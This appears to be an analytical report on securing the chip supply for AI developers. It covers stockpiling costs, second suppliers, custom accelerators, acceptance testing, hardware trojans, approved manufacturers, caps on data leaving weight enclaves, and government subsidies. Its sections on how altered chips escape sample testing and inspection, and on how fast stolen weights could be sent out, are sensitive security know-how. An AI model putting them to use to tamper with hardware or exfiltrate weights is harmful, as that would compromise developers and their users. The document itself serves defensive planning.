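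Installing the oldest chips first and refilling the warehouse doesn't avoid the loss, because every chip then goes into use 26 weeks late. On purchases of $10.4 billion a year, this delay costs about $1.3 billion. Borrowing the $5.2 billion at 9%, the normal rate on Broadcom's notes to Anthropic, would add $470 million a year.

The stockpile in the example therefore costs roughly $1.7 billion a year. If the chance of a long foundry stoppage is 2% a year, as in the earlier invented example, the stockpile pays for itself only if it would be worth more than $83 billion during such a stoppage, nearly five times Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. Its 26 weeks of stock would still cover only half of a 52-week stoppage.

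This result could change if prices rise or a stoppage is more likely than assumed. A buyer that had filled its warehouse before memory prices began climbing in mid-2025 might have made money on the stock. A developer that thinks a stoppage is much more likely than 2% a year, perhaps because it expects a blockade of Taiwan, should be willing to pay more for a stockpile. At 10% a year, the emergency value needed to justify the stockpile drops to $17 billion.

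A company short of compute is better off installing every accelerator as it arrives than storing spares in a warehouse. It can decide in advance which experiments to stop in an emergency. The chips are used in the meantime, and the ones freed in an emergency are already connected and tested.

Stockpiling makes far more sense for cheap parts. If each accelerator needs two cooling connectors at $50, a week's supply costs $500,000. In the earlier example, the connector maker needed 20 weeks to recover and the developer had four weeks of stock. Another 16 weeks of stock would close the gap for $8 million. Connectors also become obsolete slowly, unless the developer changes its rack design.

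Processor dies are somewhere in between. Memory is most of an accelerator's component cost, so holding spare dies would cost a vendor much less than holding finished accelerators. The dies would help if wafer production stopped while packaging continued, but not if an earthquake halted both.

The best-documented stockpiles come from companies that feared losing access to suppliers. Huawei's inventories rose 73% in 2019, to about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion), as US restrictions tightened. The stockpile gave Huawei time, but its consumer business still lost about half its revenue in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. New US rules that October left billions of dollars of Chinese orders in doubt, so buyers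 could rely only on chips that had already arrived.

### Paying for another source

Large buyers have sometimes created a second supplier. In the early 1980s IBM would not depend on Intel alone for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed its designs to AMD. The arrangement worked for a few years, but Intel then declined to share its newer 386 processor with AMD, and the two companies went to arbitration.

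Such a license would help less today. AMD had its own factories, whereas a modern designer that received Nvidia's blueprints would probably have TSMC make the chips. The buyer would also have to pay to adapt the design for a different foundry.

When buyers can't get a second supplier, they can pay to strengthen the one they have. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to give ASML about €1.4 billion for research, largely on EUV lithography, and to buy shares in it. ASML's EUV machines reached volume production about seven years later. All three companies got the technology they needed but still depend on ASML.

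Designing a custom chip has become the most popular route for AI companies. OpenAI's first, Jalapeño, is for running trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June and says it went from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. Tom's Hardware reports that such a chip usually takes a year and a half to two years to design, and also attributes the speed to Broadcom's reuse of circuits from one customer's chip in the next. The Decoder reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips, which would help spread the cost.

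Jalapeño, OpenAI's custom chip, gives the company an alternative if Nvidia raises prices or favors other customers. It does little to protect against a factory stoppage at TSMC, which manufactures it, according to Fortune (2026). TSMC also makes most custom accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The article estimates that Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the business of helping companies design custom chips, while Nvidia has about 70% of the AI chip market. A developer that leaves Nvidia for a custom chip may be moving into a market with even fewer sellers.

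Anthropic's planned chip could be an exception, since Samsung is its reported manufacturer (Martindale 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). Anthropic is building its own design team in response to a processor shortage (Wang 2026, *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*), but a first chip would cover only part of its needs.

Faster chip design could make second foundries more practical. The earlier estimate for moving an accelerator to a new foundry was 84 weeks, including 40 for the new layout. If AI tools halved the layout work, the total would fall to 64 weeks. Making and testing the first samples would still take as long.

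### Testing and inspecting what arrives

These purchases don't help if the hardware has been altered. For accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues rely first on SR-5(2), under which developers test a sample before accepting a delivery. The tests check whether memory isolation stops the host server from reading the accelerator's memory, whether the chip can prove its identity cryptographically, and whether it rejects unsigned firmware.

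Sampling finds common problems well but often misses rare ones. Suppose a developer receives 20,000 accelerators and tests a random 200. Each altered chip has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all k altered chips is about 0.99 to the power k.

| Altered chips among 20,000 | Chance that a sample of 200 includes none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% |

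To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 altered chips, the developer would have to test about 2,800 chips. A dishonest dealer who mixes in old chips to make money would probably replace enough of them to be caught, but a spy who needs only a few chips in the right servers would not. Attackers are also limited because a large model is spread over many accelerators, so a single altered chip normally holds only a slice of the weights.

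The harder problem is an alteration that the tests can't detect. If someone changed the design at the foundry, every chip would have the flaw, and testing all 20,000 would be no better than testing one. The three acceptance tests show that the expected security features work, but a chip with a hidden extra circuit could pass all of them.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows how subtle such a change can be. The researchers weakened Intel's design for a random number generator by changing the impurities in a few transistors. They left the wiring alone, so the altered circuit would look normal under ordinary optical inspection. Its output would still pass Intel's built-in self-test and NIST's randomness tests, but an attacker could guess it.

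SR-10 adds physical inspection, before first use and periodically afterward. X-rays can reveal an extra component inside a chip package without damaging the package, but they can't show individual transistors. For that, a laboratory has to grind the chip down and photograph it with an electron microscope. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* to compare chips with design files that differed from them in 40 places, and found 37 of the differences. All three misses were in the chip made on a 28nm process, the most advanced of the four processes they examined. Leading accelerators use even more advanced processes, from 3nm to 5nm.

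This method destroys the chip to compare it with its original layout. Designers such as Nvidia and Google are unlikely to give a customer the layout, so the designer or an auditor that both sides trust would have to make the comparison. Destroying 200 accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $8 million, or 1% of an $800 million delivery.

A developer also needs physical access to the hardware to inspect it. It can't send a cloud company's chips to a laboratory if it only rents cloud capacity, and if it leases chips, it needs the owner's consent for tests that destroy them. CNA reported that Anthropic told investors it is moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips. This should make inspection easier to arrange, though Anthropic did not give that as its reason.

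### Approved makers and the Trusted Foundry program

Buyers can also reduce tampering by restricting whom they buy from. Thiergart and colleagues recommend qualified bidders lists and qualified manufacturers lists under SR-11, the control on authenticity. The US military has long kept such lists of chip makers whose production lines have passed its audits. The lists are effective against counterfeits, which tend to enter through brokers and resellers.

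This is another reason to secure supply early. A developer with a long contract can refuse to buy from brokers during a shortage, and one with a few weeks of stock has time to inspect each delivery. The stock also needs guarding, because a warehouse is a convenient place to tamper with chips.

The US Department of Defense began the Trusted Foundry program in the mid-2000s with IBM's chip plants, which GlobalFoundries took over in 2015. A defense agency accredits companies for specific steps, such as design, mask making, manufacturing or packaging, and checks that they can protect a chip from tampering. Private companies can use the program only when they are working on a government contract, but Thiergart and colleagues think it could be useful for some components if the government cooperates.

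GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7nm and smaller processes in 2018, so it can't make the processor for a leading accelerator. It could make simpler chips that have a lot of control over a server, such as a management controller or a security chip that checks firmware.

These are also the best candidates for SA-20, under which an organization develops a critical component itself. Thiergart and colleagues recommend custom development where the supply chain risk is unacceptable, and tell developers to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so they can maintain the result. A developer that wrote its own firmware for management controllers would no longer need the small vendor from the earlier example, but it would have to find and fix every bug without the vendor's help. A custom accelerator is a much weaker defense against tampering, because the foundry still handles the design.

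### Limiting what an altered chip can do

A developer that can't rule out a backdoor can still make it less useful. In the SL5 standard, accelerators that handle the most sensitive models sit in weight enclaves, which are isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Hardware at the boundary caps how fast data can leave.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and outbound traffic is capped at one megabit per second. A thief would need 16 million seconds, about 185 days, to send out the weights, even with the whole connection to themselves and nobody noticing. At ten megabits per second, it would take about 18.5 days. Thiergart and colleagues leave open what the right threshold is.

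A cap on how much data can leave the enclave works regardless of which supplier's chip is compromised, which makes it an unusually good substitute for a trustworthy second source. It works only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave. That may be true for a model doing research inside the company, but the cap is a poor fit for one that serves millions of customers. It also makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. The cap doesn't protect against sabotage, because an attacker who only wants to switch the chips off may not need to send any data out.

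### When security requirements shrink the choice

The SL5 standard contains a conflict that it does not discuss directly. It says developers should diversify critical components where feasible, and a separate control, SA-17, tells them to choose components so that several suppliers are available. But it also says their contracts should require accelerators to have a list of security features that no leading product fully provides.

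The security features include a protected identity key, encryption of the links between chips, and memory isolation controlled by the accelerator itself. On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. Nvidia's protections also exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point to a research design, Ascend-CC, that doesn't require trusting the main processor. It is built around Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which American developers can't realistically buy because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could violate export controls.

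The standard lists the availability of suitable accelerators "in time for deployment" as an open question. Suppose four vendors each have an independent 50% chance of shipping every required feature by 2028. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, but the chance that at least two do is 69%. If each vendor's chance is 25%, the figures are 68% and 26%. A developer could easily end up with one eligible vendor or none.

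Thiergart and colleagues require diversity only "where feasible" but do not qualify the security features this way, so if only one vendor offered those features, a developer following the text would buy from that vendor alone. That is reasonable in a standard aimed at state hackers, because a second vendor adds to the risk of theft, but it makes measures that compensate for the lack of a second supplier more important.

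Most of the accelerator requirements apply only inside weight enclaves, which limits the conflict. A second vendor's chips could still do less sensitive work, as in the reserve arrangement described earlier. If the qualifying vendor stopped delivering, the developer could move other work off that vendor's chips to free them for the enclaves.

Thiergart and colleagues also mention an approach that needs no new vendor features. A developer can merge many small operations into a few large programs, check that no program leaks data, and allow nothing else to run. This could make more vendors' existing chips usable for that purpose. The developer would have to write and check the programs separately for each kind of chip, on top of the tuning that a second platform already needs.

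Several developers could also agree on one set of security features, so that a vendor could design them once and sell them to all of them. The SL5 Task Force is a natural place to do this because its members include both developers and chip providers. Competing developers that also coordinated their purchases would need antitrust advice.

### Asking governments to act

The economic case for government help is that each buyer would get only part of the benefit of a second foundry. Suppose keeping one going costs $20 billion more than buying everything from the leader, and saves each of ten large buyers $5 billion in expected losses. Together the buyers would save $50 billion, but none would pay $20 billion alone to save $5 billion. They could share the cost, though each would be better off if the others paid.

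Governments already spend heavily on this. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants, Samsung up to $4.7 billion for Texas, and SK hynix up to $458 million for a memory packaging plant in Indiana. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories to 35% of qualifying investment, for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant less than four weeks before that deadline. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Japan has put more than 1.7 trillion yen into Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce 2nm chips from 2027.

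Much of this money pays for new locations rather than new suppliers. TSMC's Arizona plants would keep running after an earthquake in Tainan, but they would share any problem in TSMC's management, software or process designs. Support for Intel, Samsung and Rapidus does more for supplier diversity but is riskier, because those companies may never win enough customers to survive without it.

Critics also object to the cost of making chips in the US. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that it was about 50% higher than in Taiwan, but AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company 5% to 20% more. Even a 20% increase on the processor die would add little to an accelerator's final price, given the cost of the memory.

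The effect of the subsidies is harder to judge. TSMC's $6.6 billion in grants is about 2.5% of the $265 billion it plans to spend in Arizona, so the company might have built much of this without them. The tax credit is worth far more, but TSMC's customers and the threat of tariffs have also pushed it to build in the US.

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the government's stake in Intel would lead the company to make decisions increasingly for political rather than commercial reasons. Other chip designers might also wonder whether the government would press them to use Intel's factories. Supporters of the stake can reply that Intel is the only American company close to making leading-edge chips for other companies, and that private investors had not been willing to pay for a second source.

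A developer should also consider who would get chips first in a crisis. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to fill its orders ahead of others. If a war cut off Taiwan, the Arizona plants might have to fill orders from the military and defense contractors first, and a developer that had counted on those plants as its second source could have to wait.
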